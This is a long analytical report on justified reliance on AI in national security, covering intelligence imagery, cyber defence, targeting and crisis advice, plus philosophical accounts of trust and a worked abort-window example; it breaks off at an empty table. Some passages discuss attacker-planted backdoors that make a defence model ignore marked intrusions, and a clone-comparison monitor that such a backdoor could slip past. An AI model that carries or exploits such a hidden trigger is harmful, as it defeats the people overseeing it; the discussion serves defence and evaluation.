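# Justified reliance on AI systems in national security decision-making

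## What security organisations hand to AI systems

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and cyber defenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to search more material than their staff could read, and increasingly to draft judgements and proposals based on the results. These organisations cannot fully foresee how the systems will behave. The question of justified reliance is when they still have good grounds to base a decision on a system's output, such as a decision to warn a minister, cut off a network or bomb a building. Reliance here means handing a task to a system while keeping some control over it, including the power to stop it.

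Delegation is an old practice in national security. Martin, in *AI and expertise*, describes intelligence as a delegation by decision-makers of "their senses and sense-making". A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles, so both depend on people to collect and interpret information for them. When those people use AI systems, the decision-makers depend on those systems too.

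### Four kinds of use

The most established use is sorting intelligence. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery for US forces and policymakers, and its NGA Maven program uses image-recognition software to pick out objects of interest. Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told a House subcommittee in March that the program produces millions of detections and has more than 30,000 active users. Military commands report that it has cut the time needed to find an object by as much as 80 percent in some cases. The agency has little choice but to automate some of this work, as its director, Bredenkamp (2026), expects the volume of incoming data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Markham's testimony covers speed but gives no error rates. The agency itself claims, in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, that its models have improved to match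 or exceed human performance.

Cyber defenders also use AI to sort through large volumes of data. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian government networks, collects terabytes of traffic logs every day. In its December 2024 inventory of AI uses, CISA describes software that finds patterns in these logs without labelled examples of attacks and highlights departures from those patterns. Analysts then query the data and choose which alerts to investigate. By May 2026, agency officials were saying that security operations had gained more from AI automation than any other part of the agency (CyberScoop, 2026).

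US forces use the Maven Smart System to nominate targets. The platform, made by the software company Palantir, merges data streams and intelligence reports for commanders. It is a different product from NGA Maven, though both grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used the platform with Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Both figures measure pace, but not how many proposed targets people rejected or how many were wrong.

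Public evidence is thinnest for the use of AI to advise leaders in a crisis, and the clearest examples come from exercises. Markham said that in February 2026 NGA analysts working inside US Indo-Pacific Command tested AI tools in simulated crises and conflicts during KEEN EDGE, an exercise with Japan and Australia. Those tools supported a military staff, not political leaders. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, came closer to testing advice to leaders. They put 16 senior British officials through an imagined election-security crisis and gave them invented outputs from a plausible but non-existent AI system. Across the wider study, which also included interviews and focus groups, decision-makers had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to work out causes, and they accepted its findings more readily when other sources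 agreed. The officials knew that researchers were watching and that no election was at stake, so the exercise is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real crisis.

### Advising and acting

All four examples involve decision-support systems, which advise a person who formally makes the decision. Other systems take actions that affect the world without anyone approving them beforehand. Some of these are mundane. For example, CISA uses a commercial security product that applies rules against data leaks without manual configuration, and another that retunes wireless networks.

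The CIA expects to hand more work to AI systems. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements and check drafts against professional standards, but would not do the thinking for them. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Accounts differ on how far the agency has already gone. In Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis says only that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, whereas Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement. Even if Semafor's account is right, the system was still advising, because a person had to read the report and act on it.

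The distinction is less firm than it looks, because a system that advises on what to examine also determines what goes unexamined. A CISA analyst can dismiss a bad alert but has no particular reason to open logs the software did not flag, so for those logs the software's output is in practice the decision. Hughes and colleagues describe a version of this risk in which a system tuned to familiar patterns keeps searching the same data while what it is meant to find lies elsewhere. Target lists pose a similar problem, because a commander can strike out an entry but will find it much harder to notice that one is missing.

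### What a trained model is

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules. To build a trained model, they instead set up a mathematical structure with a great many adjustable numbers and run a procedure that alters the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. The finished model is the resulting set of numbers, which turns an input into an output. A model trained to tell missile launchers from fuel trucks therefore has no written rule that someone could check. The main reason to expect a good answer on a new image is that the image resembles those used in training, and models can do badly when it does not.

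A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, usually with a score attached. CISA runs one on the threat reports that companies and public bodies send in. The classifier considers, among other things, whether the technical details have appeared before or whether analysts have verified them, and gives each report a confidence score that helps analysts choose what to read first. Because a classifier does one job and has few possible answers, testers can run it on cases where they already know the correct answer and count the mistakes.

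A language model is harder to test than an older, narrow system because it has no fixed list of possible outputs to score. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions, and it will attempt almost any task a user can describe. CISAChat, the agency's in-house assistant, searches internal documents and writes an answer to whatever staff ask, and the agency requires them to check that answer before using it. A paragraph can be right about the location of a unit and wrong about its purpose, and summarising cables well is poor evidence that a model will rank targets well. Kane and Chaudhry add that generative models, unlike narrow systems, keep changing after they are fielded, so a test passed before deployment goes out of date.

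The form of the output matters too. Language models produce confident, well-organised prose rather than a recognisable score such as 0.7. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that analysts may give such assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Organisations also chain models together, so that one works on the output of another. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can then build up in unforeseen ways.

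### False alarms, misses and base rates

A detection system can raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless, or it can miss something it was built to find. Most classifiers produce a score, and their operators choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the model perfectly separates harmless cases from the ones it is meant to detect.

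The usefulness of an alert depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of examined cases that are what the system is looking for. Suppose a detector examines a million network connections a day, catches 99 percent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. These figures are invented and favourable to the detector.

| Base rate | Hostile connections caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are genuine |
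|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |

The detector is identical in every row. In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of hostile cases that the system catches and $f$ the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, then the chance that an alert is genuine is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

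When $b$ is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so an overall accuracy figure means little by itself. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a program that never raised an alert would be right 99.99 percent of the time.

How bad a result 1 percent is depends on whether the detector advises people or acts on its own. The detector in the bottom row would help a team of analysts, because it cuts a million connections down to about ten thousand while missing only one of the hundred attacks. But if every alert automatically cut off the connection, the detector would cut off about a hundred harmless connections for each attack it stopped.

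### Who the user is

Several parties use such a system, and each sees different information. An analyst or operator sees individual outputs and can sometimes compare them with the raw image or log. A commander sees a list or a recommendation, often after the operator has worked on it, and has to decide in the time available. The office that approves the system for service sees test results and documentation, and will probably never look at a live case. A minister sees a conclusion, perhaps a single sentence, and may not know that AI contributed to it.

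Hughes and colleagues trace this chain in the British system. The intelligence agencies collect information, all-source analysts combine the agencies' reporting with everything else known on the subject, and ministers and senior officials receive the finished assessment. AI can be used in collection or analysis, so an all-source analyst may be using the output of a model that another organisation ran. The study assigns responsibility for evaluating error rates to the body that produces the assessment, and recommends a formal accreditation programme for the AI systems. It found that decision-makers' knowledge of AI varied greatly, so it proposes giving ministers plain-language assessments, with technical detail available on request.

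The operator needs to know whether a particular alert is right, and the approving office needs to know whether the system is good enough for a given job. The minister mostly needs to know whether the people further down have done their part. Good grounds for one party's reliance do not automatically justify another's. For example, an office may approve a system on sound evidence from one region, and an operator may then use it somewhere the evidence does not cover.

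### What sets national security apart

Hospitals and banks also use classifiers to look for rare things, and banks have criminals working against them. National security is unusual in that so many of the difficulties occur together, and in severe forms.

Foreign states have the motive and the means to defeat the system. They can hide what it looks for, feed it false signals or tamper with the data it relies on. Markham told Congress that several nations are developing ways to jam or falsify satellite navigation signals, and an opponent willing to do that has reason to study an image classifier too. A good test result therefore shows how the system performs against the enemy's past behaviour, which can change. Hughes and colleagues did not study such attacks, so their findings about officials' confidence cover only systems that nobody has interfered with.

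Secrecy limits who can look for faults and how models are built. According to Harper, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. The events that matter most, such as a surprise attack, are also rare, so there are few examples for training or testing, and the base rate is closer to the one in the bottom row of the table.

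Feedback is scarce as well. A bank usually learns whether a payment was fraudulent from whether the customer complains. An intelligence service may never learn whether its judgement was right, or may learn too late for the answer to be of use. If a warning leads to precautions that prevent an attack, for example, the service may not be able to tell whether the attack was coming. In 2004, the year after the invasion of Iraq, Britain's Butler Review found that key official judgements before the war had not reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. Scarce feedback is a particular problem for AI because models tend to get worse as conditions diverge from their training data. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found such decline in 91 percent of cases. An organisation that doesn't see its errors may miss this decline and keep using the model without retraining it.

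Mistakes in national security can also be harder to reverse than a bank's mistake in blocking a customer's card, which it can make up for with a refund. Nobody can recall a bomb that has landed, and a false warning of attack may set off a response that no later correction undoes.

### How widely organisations used AI by late 2026

By late 2026 this was routine practice, at least in the United States, where most of the public figures come from. The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September, by Mazol's count. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had by then replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard was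 pursuing it in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose generative AI service, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). These counts show how many people have access, but they are a poor guide to how many decisions depend on the output, since someone who tidies up a memo counts the same as someone who ranks targets.

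Intelligence agencies publish less about their use of AI. According to Ellis, the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Semafor reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to speed up analytic work that now takes days or weeks.

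Leaders know that this carries risk. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Hughes and colleagues argue for the same conclusion more carefully. British standards require intelligence assessments to be comprehensive, and analysts with more data than they can read may miss connections if they do not use AI. On that view, deciding not to use AI also needs good grounds.

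## Trust, reliance and confidence

In *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi reviewed the AI standards that the United States, China, the European Union and others were drafting in 2019. They objected that all the standards aimed to make people trust the technology. They argued that this is the wrong aim for cyber defence, and that security organisations should want reliable systems that stay under their control.

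The objection depends on its definitions of trust and reliance. Trust means delegating a task with "no (or a very minimal level of) control" over how the system performs it. Reliance, in the sense used so far, leaves the user some control, especially the power to end the task. For example, a network team trusts its software if it lets the software disconnect suspicious computers and never checks or reverses what it does. If the team can reconnect a computer or switch the software off, it is relying on the software instead.

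Taddeo and colleagues think that trust in this sense is unjustified in cyber defence because nobody can work out how trustworthy the systems are. They define trustworthiness as a prediction, based on past behaviour, of how likely the system is to behave as expected, combined with a measure of what its user stands to lose if it does not. Past behaviour is a poor guide here because an attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden association that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. They still want organisations to delegate work to AI, but under supervision.

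The supervisor need not be a person. One recommended control is a clone, a second copy of the system that runs in protected conditions and undergoes regular mock attacks. If the deployed copy's behaviour differs from the clone's by more than a set amount, the organisation receives an alert. The clone carries any backdoor the original has, so comparing the two exposes the backdoor only if the trigger reaches one copy and not the other. The method would still give an organisation some control over a system too fast for anyone to watch.

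Under these definitions, trust is an arrangement that does not depend on how the people in it feel. For example, a crew that fears its ship's automatic gun but cannot stop it would still count as trusting the gun.

### Good will and choice

Philosophers writing about trust have mostly looked at motives. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier (1986) defined trust as reliance on another person's good will, as opposed to their habits or fears. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down. She adds that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." People who learn that someone has poisoned food in the shops, for example, may have to keep buying it and count on security guards to frighten the poisoner off.

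Baier wrote that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that this wording is milder than the view later philosophers often took her to hold, that broken trust is always betrayal. "Let down" suits many failures by the people around an AI system. An engineer who forgets to pass on a known fault, for example, has let the operator down without betraying anyone. The system itself can neither betray the operator nor let them down, because it never had any good will towards them.

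Baier's distinction and the one based on control can classify the same relationship differently. A commander may trust a deputy's good will completely and still check every order the deputy drafts, which Taddeo and colleagues would call reliance. The automatic gun's crew trusts it in Taddeo and colleagues' sense but merely relies on it in Baier's.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguishes confidence from trust by whether people see themselves as having a choice. Confidence is expecting things to go well without considering any alternative, as when someone leaves home in the morning without a weapon. Trust is choosing a course of action while knowing that someone else's behaviour could make one regret it, as when parents hire a babysitter. Luhmann adds that trust requires the possible harm to be greater than the benefit, since otherwise a person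 would just calculate that the risk was worth taking. People whose trust is disappointed regret their own choice, rather than blaming something outside themselves as they do when confidence fails.

Trust turns into confidence when people conclude that they cannot avoid the relationship, and the change reverses if they find that they can. Something like this shift from trust to confidence can happen when an organisation retires its older tools. The office that adopts a targeting platform chooses it over alternatives and can later regret the choice. An analyst who arrives after the platform has replaced the older systems, as the Maven Smart System has at the Pentagon, has no alternative. A minister who does not know that AI contributed to an assessment is even further from having decided to trust the AI.

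### Whether anyone can trust a machine

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, and compares three accounts of trust to show why. On all three, a person who trusts expects the other party to do something, believes it is competent and is vulnerable if it fails. The rational account requires nothing more, so trusting amounts to making a good prediction. The affective account adds that the other party acts out of good will. The normative account adds that the other party has a commitment to the person and can be blamed for breaking it.

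A missile-warning system can meet only the conditions of the rational account, which Ryan thinks describes reliance rather than trust. Ryan uses the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff decently because he fears legal penalties. The women can predict his behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) agree with critics that treating AI as morally trustworthy is a category mistake. They argue that trusting someone means expecting that person to do the right thing for the right reasons, and that AI systems cannot recognise reasons as right or wrong. They want developers to aim instead for reliability, which they define as consistent competence. A reliable system tends to succeed at its task in actual cases and would also succeed in relevant cases that have not arisen. They cite as unreliable a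 child-welfare tool whose risk scores seemed to users to change at random when they reran it on the same case.

Dorsch and Deroy argue that a user who knows how reliable a tool is can decide how far to rely on it, and gains nothing from believing that it means well. They limit this claim to models trained on data for which correct answers exist. The claim therefore covers an image classifier, but does not clearly cover a language model that drafts a judgement about a foreign leader's intentions.

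Ryan also has a practical worry that calling an AI system trustworthy may shift responsibility away from the people who build and use it. If faulty software makes a self-driving car crash, the manufacturer should not be able to escape blame by pointing to the car's autonomy. On this view, people can still trust the manufacturer while only relying on the car.

*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* replies that critics such as Ryan take their standards from relationships between people and never show that those standards suit machines. Accounts of trust that ignore motives may suit machines better. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) defend one such account against four commentators, holding that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations. As *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) explains, an AI system's obligations come from its functions, both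 those its designers intended and those it has acquired through a history of successful performance. Good will can strengthen trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. A missile detector that keeps missing missiles fails at its function. Philosophers can disagree about whether it has broken an obligation or is just defective, but the answer doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to use it.

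*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) reserves the word "reliance" for machines to which people attribute no intentions, and argues that people do attribute intentions to AI, even though AI has none. By its definition, a person trusts a model if they see a risk, believe that the model can keep to a contract, and accept being vulnerable to what it does. A contract here is any expectation of the model, such as that it will find vehicles in desert imagery. The model is trustworthy if it can keep to the contract, whether or not anyone believes it can.

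The contract is the most useful part of this account, because "we trust the model" means little until someone specifies what they trust it to do. The definition of trustworthiness also improves on the one in Taddeo and colleagues, which includes the user's prediction, because a model with no backdoor may be capable of its task even if nobody can know this. Making trust depend on attributed intentions is less helpful. If two operators used identical consoles and faced identical risks, but only one thought of the system as trying to do something, only that operator would be trusting it.

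The everyday word "trust" covers more than one attitude. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people use words connected with trust and found that the words fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust and the last two moral trust. People are usually more concerned with performance in machines, but Wood argues that moral trust matters in war. For example, one targeting system might strike enemy vehicles very reliably but take no account of nearby civilians, while another might strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint. Asking which is more trustworthy, without saying in which sense, treats two different qualities as one.

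The same example can be described without moral trust. Holding fire when civilians are close is a behaviour, and testers can measure how often a system does it, so it can go into the contract alongside finding vehicles. Whether anyone cares about the civilians is then a question about the designers and commanders. Wood makes a similar concession about sincerity, doubting that an AI system could be sincere.

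### Operators as handlers

Wood proposes that soldiers see themselves as handlers of AI systems, like the handlers of combat dogs. Other writers have compared military AI to child soldiers, which Wood thinks exaggerates its unpredictability, or to centaurs, which makes the machine sound like an extension of its user. Wood considers a dog a better comparison because it is trained and usually dependable but can still act against its handler's wishes. Although nobody can see into a dog's mind, its handler knows from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave.

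Under this proposal, handlers would take part in training a system and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether it was safe to "take off the leash", and afterwards they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. They would also be responsible for what the system did. This partly addresses Ryan's worry, although Ryan also wants the companies that make AI to be responsible.

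Wood acknowledges that the comparison between dogs and AI systems has several limits. Networked weapons can all make the same mistake at once, whereas one dog's mistake doesn't spread to others. Dogs go wrong because of fear or frenzy, and AI systems because of programming errors, jamming or corrupted training data, so their handlers have to watch for different signs. An AI system's mistake is also more likely to indicate a wider fault. Another danger is that soldiers can become attached to machines. Wood repeats a 2009 report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, even though such robots are meant partly to keep soldiers out of danger.

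Wood's proposal depends heavily on familiarity, which many people in national security will not have. An analyst who uses a commercial language model took no part in training it, and the supplier may change the model after the analyst has learned how it behaves. Wood argues mainly from analogy, so it is not yet known how well a handler's gut feeling predicts an AI system's errors. Wood also wants handlers to regard the systems as collaborators while remembering that they are not agents, which comes close to the anthropomorphism that Dorsch and Deroy object to.

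### An operator with seven seconds

Suppose an air-defence system detects an incoming object, classifies it as a missile and announces that it will fire in seven seconds unless the operator aborts. The seven-second figure is invented, but weapons with comparable automation have existed for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches, tracks and fires without operator input during an engagement, according to Sari (2026). In an account published by the think tank CNAS (2017), a psychologist who had served as an air-defence officer recalls that the Patriot missile system's semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, while its automatic mode was a significant jump beyond that. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, so the seven-second system qualifies even though the operator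 can abort.

The definitions give different answers about whether the operator trusts the system or relies on it.

| Basis of the definition | What settles the question | Answer for this operator |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Whether the operator has more than minimal control | Reliance if seven seconds allow real control, otherwise trust |
| Good will | Whether the system means well | Reliance, however long the window |
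| Choice | Whether the operator considers an alternative | Trust if the operator weighs aborting, otherwise confidence |
| Attributed intent | Whether the operator sees the system as having intentions | Trust if so, otherwise reliance |

The length of the window matters directly only under the control-based definition, which does not specify how much control counts as more than minimal. The operator can stop the system from firing, but stopping it for a good reason is harder, because within seven seconds the operator has to notice the announcement, check evidence other than the system's own label, reach a view and press the button.

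Suppose the system announces 100 engagements, of which 10 are mistakes. One operator has no other evidence and aborts one in five at random, which prevents 2 of the mistakes and 18 of the correct engagements. Of the 80 that go ahead, 8 are mistakes, so the error rate is still 10 percent. A second operator has a separate radar feed and enough time to read it, and stops 8 mistakes and 4 correct engagements. Of the 88 that go ahead, 2 are mistakes, or about 2 percent. In general, if $m$ is the share of announced engagements that are mistakes, $p$ the share of mistakes that the operator aborts and $q$ the share of correct engagements that the operator aborts, then the error rate among those that go ahead is

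$$\frac{m(1-p)}{m(1-p) + (1-m)(1-q)}$$

This equals $m$ whenever $p = q$ and the operator lets some engagements through. An operator who cannot tell good engagements from bad ones can change how often the system fires but not how often it is wrong when it does. Although both operators have the same button and the same seven seconds, the first is trusting the system with each shot, regardless of the manual's terminology, while the second is relying on it.

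Even the first operator has some control over a whole watch, because after one bad shot the operator can switch the system to a mode that requires approval, or turn it off. The crew therefore relies on the system for the night's defence but trusts it with each shot. This control can't prevent the first bad shot, which could hit an airliner.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) raises the same problem, asking when a person with very little time to veto an attack is actually able to do so. Proposed rules for autonomous weapons differ on this. According to a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, cited in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), some contributors to the debate ask for "sufficient time for deliberation", and others for the ability to intervene "at any point in time". An abort button that works throughout the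 seven seconds arguably meets the second requirement, which sounds stricter, even if nobody can think that fast.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for time-critical defences. It also warns that short windows and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its reliability merits, turn supervision into rubber-stamping. A minimum time is more definite than current US policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The group's *minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* points out that an operator could comply with that policy by approving a recommendation after merely scanning it. But the first operator in the example would meet the five-second rule with two seconds to spare and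 still have no way to spot a mistake.

Another approach is to exercise human judgement earlier. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that the Pentagon should define appropriate human judgement for the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. The Red Cross has called for effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. *Meaningful human command* (2023) questions whether that kind of control is possible at such speeds and explores directives that people would set before deploying the system. Similarly, a dog handler makes the main decision before letting the dog off the leash. Early decisions can prevent many errors, for example by keeping the system away from busy air routes, and they give the commander real control over the deployment. But they cannot respond to an airliner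 that strays off course during the seven seconds.

### The definitions a security organisation needs

Definitions based on control are the most useful for judging when a security organisation may base a decision on an AI system's output. An organisation has no way to give a model good will, but it can measure how many mistakes its operators catch and give them more time or better evidence. These definitions need two additions. They have to specify the task, since the same crew can trust a system with one task and rely on it for another. They also have to require that control include a real chance of catching errors.

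The choice of definition affects how much evidence the organisation should demand. The case for using the system can rest partly on its operators if they can catch errors. Otherwise, it has to rest almost entirely on evidence about the system and the conditions in which it will run. Describing an operator who cannot catch errors as relying on the system would let an organisation wrongly count that operator as a safeguard.

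Using "trust" in this way does not imply that machines have motives. Ryan and Jacovi and colleagues agree that an AI system has no real intent behind its output, so much of their disagreement is over the word. The rest is partly an empirical question about whether talk of trust leads people to expect too much of machines or to excuse the companies that make them. Baier's sense of "trust" still applies to those companies, because a supplier that promises to report faults and then doesn't has let its customers down.

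In Luhmann's sense, people have confidence in a system when they rely on it without considering alternatives. Such people have probably never asked for evidence that the system works. Engineers use "justified confidence" to mean a well-grounded belief that a system will perform as required. An organisation can have a great deal of confidence in a system in Luhmann's sense without having any justified confidence in it.

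## What makes trust justified or unjustified

Trust in an AI system is justified when there are good grounds for expecting the system to behave as required in the case at hand. People can judge trust by its outcome, by its cause, by the evidence and the stakes, or by the method that produced it, and these four standards differ on what counts as good grounds. They also apply to reliance, because an operator who can stop a system still needs a reason to leave it running.

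### The outcome

Jacovi and colleagues report that sociologists call trust in a person justified if that person did not betray it. A machine cannot betray anyone, so the equivalent for a machine is that it did its task. Under this standard, trust can be justified even if the person had no good reason for it. A commander who chose a targeting system by tossing a coin would have been justified in trusting it if its targets turned out to be correct. Nobody can apply the standard until the outcome is known, so an intelligence service that never learns whether a judgement was right can never apply it.

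Jacovi and colleagues reject it for AI on other grounds. Among people, ability and good intentions do not guarantee success. Someone who is able and willing to keep a promise may catch a cold and break it, which makes it hard to say whether that person was trustworthy. An AI system has no intentions, and Jacovi and colleagues regard its capabilities as well defined, so they think people can ask directly whether it can do the task. That is optimistic for a large model, because users often don't know what it will do with unfamiliar inputs.

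### The cause

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. A system is trustworthy if it can keep its contract, meaning whatever people expect of it. A person's trust is warranted if it would change when someone altered the system's ability to keep the contract, which must be possible at least in theory. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted, even if the system performs perfectly.

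Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Well-funded projects can afford both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, the user would trust it just as much. They also cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

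To test for warranted trust under this definition, experimenters measure how much people trust a system, change its actual ability, and measure their trust again. They might make the system's predictions worse, improve them, or replace the system with an oracle, which always answers correctly. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Suppose analysts accept 80 of every 100 recommendations from a system that is right 90 percent of the time, and experimenters secretly cut its accuracy to 60 percent. If the analysts then accept only 55, much of their trust depended on the system's ability. If they still accept 80, their trust came from something else.

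The alteration test shows whether people's trust responds to a system's ability, but not whether they trust it the right amount. If a system is wrong 40 percent of the time, an analyst who goes from accepting every recommendation to accepting 90 in 100 has responded but still accepts far too many. The test is also hard to run in a security organisation, which cannot degrade a live missile-warning system to see whether its operators trust it less. An exercise would be safer, but Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where people see a risk, so asking volunteers whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure trust. They consider methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust underdeveloped. One experiment they cite found that even data scientists were prone to unwarranted trust.

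### The evidence and the stakes

Taddeo and colleagues call trust unjustified when the expected behaviour is too unlikely or when nobody can assess how likely it is. Their idea of trustworthiness also includes what the user stands to lose.

They give no figure for "too low", but the stakes can supply one. Suppose a correct automatic response to a cyberattack saves an amount $B$, a wrong response costs an amount $L$, and the system responds correctly with probability $p$. Leaving the system to act is worthwhile on average only if

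$$p > \frac{L}{B + L}$$

If a wrong response does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, relying on the system is justified only if $p$, the probability that a response is correct, is above 0.99. Tests that place $p$ between 0.95 and 0.999 would not settle whether it is, but they would easily justify trusting the same system with a task where the harm and good were equal, because the threshold would then be 0.5.

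Taddeo and colleagues argue that a clean record cannot rule out a backdoor in an AI system. The same problem arises with human officers, since one with a clean record could still be working for a foreign power. Agencies employ officers despite this risk, but they also monitor them and limit what each can see, which is close to the supervision that Taddeo and colleagues recommend for AI.

### The method

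Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning usually do this, whereas wishful thinking, emotional attachment, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs. Justification comes in degrees, so someone who has had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing it was there than someone who glimpsed it from far away.

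On Goldman's account, a justified belief can be false, because a reliable process can still go wrong occasionally. People can also be justified without knowing it, for example when they have forgotten the good evidence that first convinced them. Since even perfect logic can lead from false premises to false conclusions, Goldman requires reasoning to be reliable only when its premises are true, but counts its conclusions as justified only if the premises were justified. An analyst who reasons impeccably from an unreliable model's output therefore reaches an unjustified conclusion.

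Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, extended Goldman's idea to computer simulations, which perform too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that researchers are justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, and they name four sources of reliability:

- checks that the program correctly implements its mathematical model and that its results match the world
- agreement between simulations built in different ways
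- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own

Durán and Formanek are stricter in one respect than Goldman, who holds that a reliable method can justify a belief even if nobody has shown that the method is reliable. They require the sources of reliability to be shown reliable too, so a researcher who appeals to a checking procedure needs reasons to think it works. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

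*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) applies the approach to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone is not enough to justify trust. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs, it scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. Durán thinks nobody is justified in believing someone is a criminal on this basis, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions rather than facial features. By reliability he means a tendency to be right, which takes more than a record of having been right most of the time. A high score on one set of photographs is weak evidence that the network would tend to be right about people outside that set, especially when no theory explains why the method should work.

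Critics of reliabilism have found it hard to say which method a person is using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) calls this the generality problem and illustrates it with a man who sees a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. His method could be "vision" or "seeing a maple in good light", and each has its own rate of success. A vehicle detector might likewise be right 95 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent in snow. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes a similar objection about medicine, where whether doctors or a diagnostic system do better can depend on the level at which they are assessed. In practice, a security organisation should use the narrowest description for which it has good evidence, so an officer who can see snow on the ground should use the figure for snow.

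Another difficulty is circularity. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, a driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time the gauge reads "full", she notes that the tank is full, and she concludes that the gauge is accurate. She never checks the tank any other way, so she could not have discovered an error in the gauge. An intelligence service could make the same mistake if it recorded a model's unchallenged outputs as successes.

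### Four cases

Suppose an analyst trusts an accurate image classifier because its display looks professional, without seeing any test results. A team trusts a ship-recognition system after testing it thoroughly in the waters where they use it, and one night it mistakes an ice-covered fishing boat for a patrol vessel. Another team trusts a network-defence system with a spotless record, not knowing that an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes it ignore any intrusion carrying a certain marker. An officer has orders to use a targeting aid that did well in its tests, but the officer is not cleared to see the results.

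| Case | Outcome | Cause | Evidence and stakes | Method |
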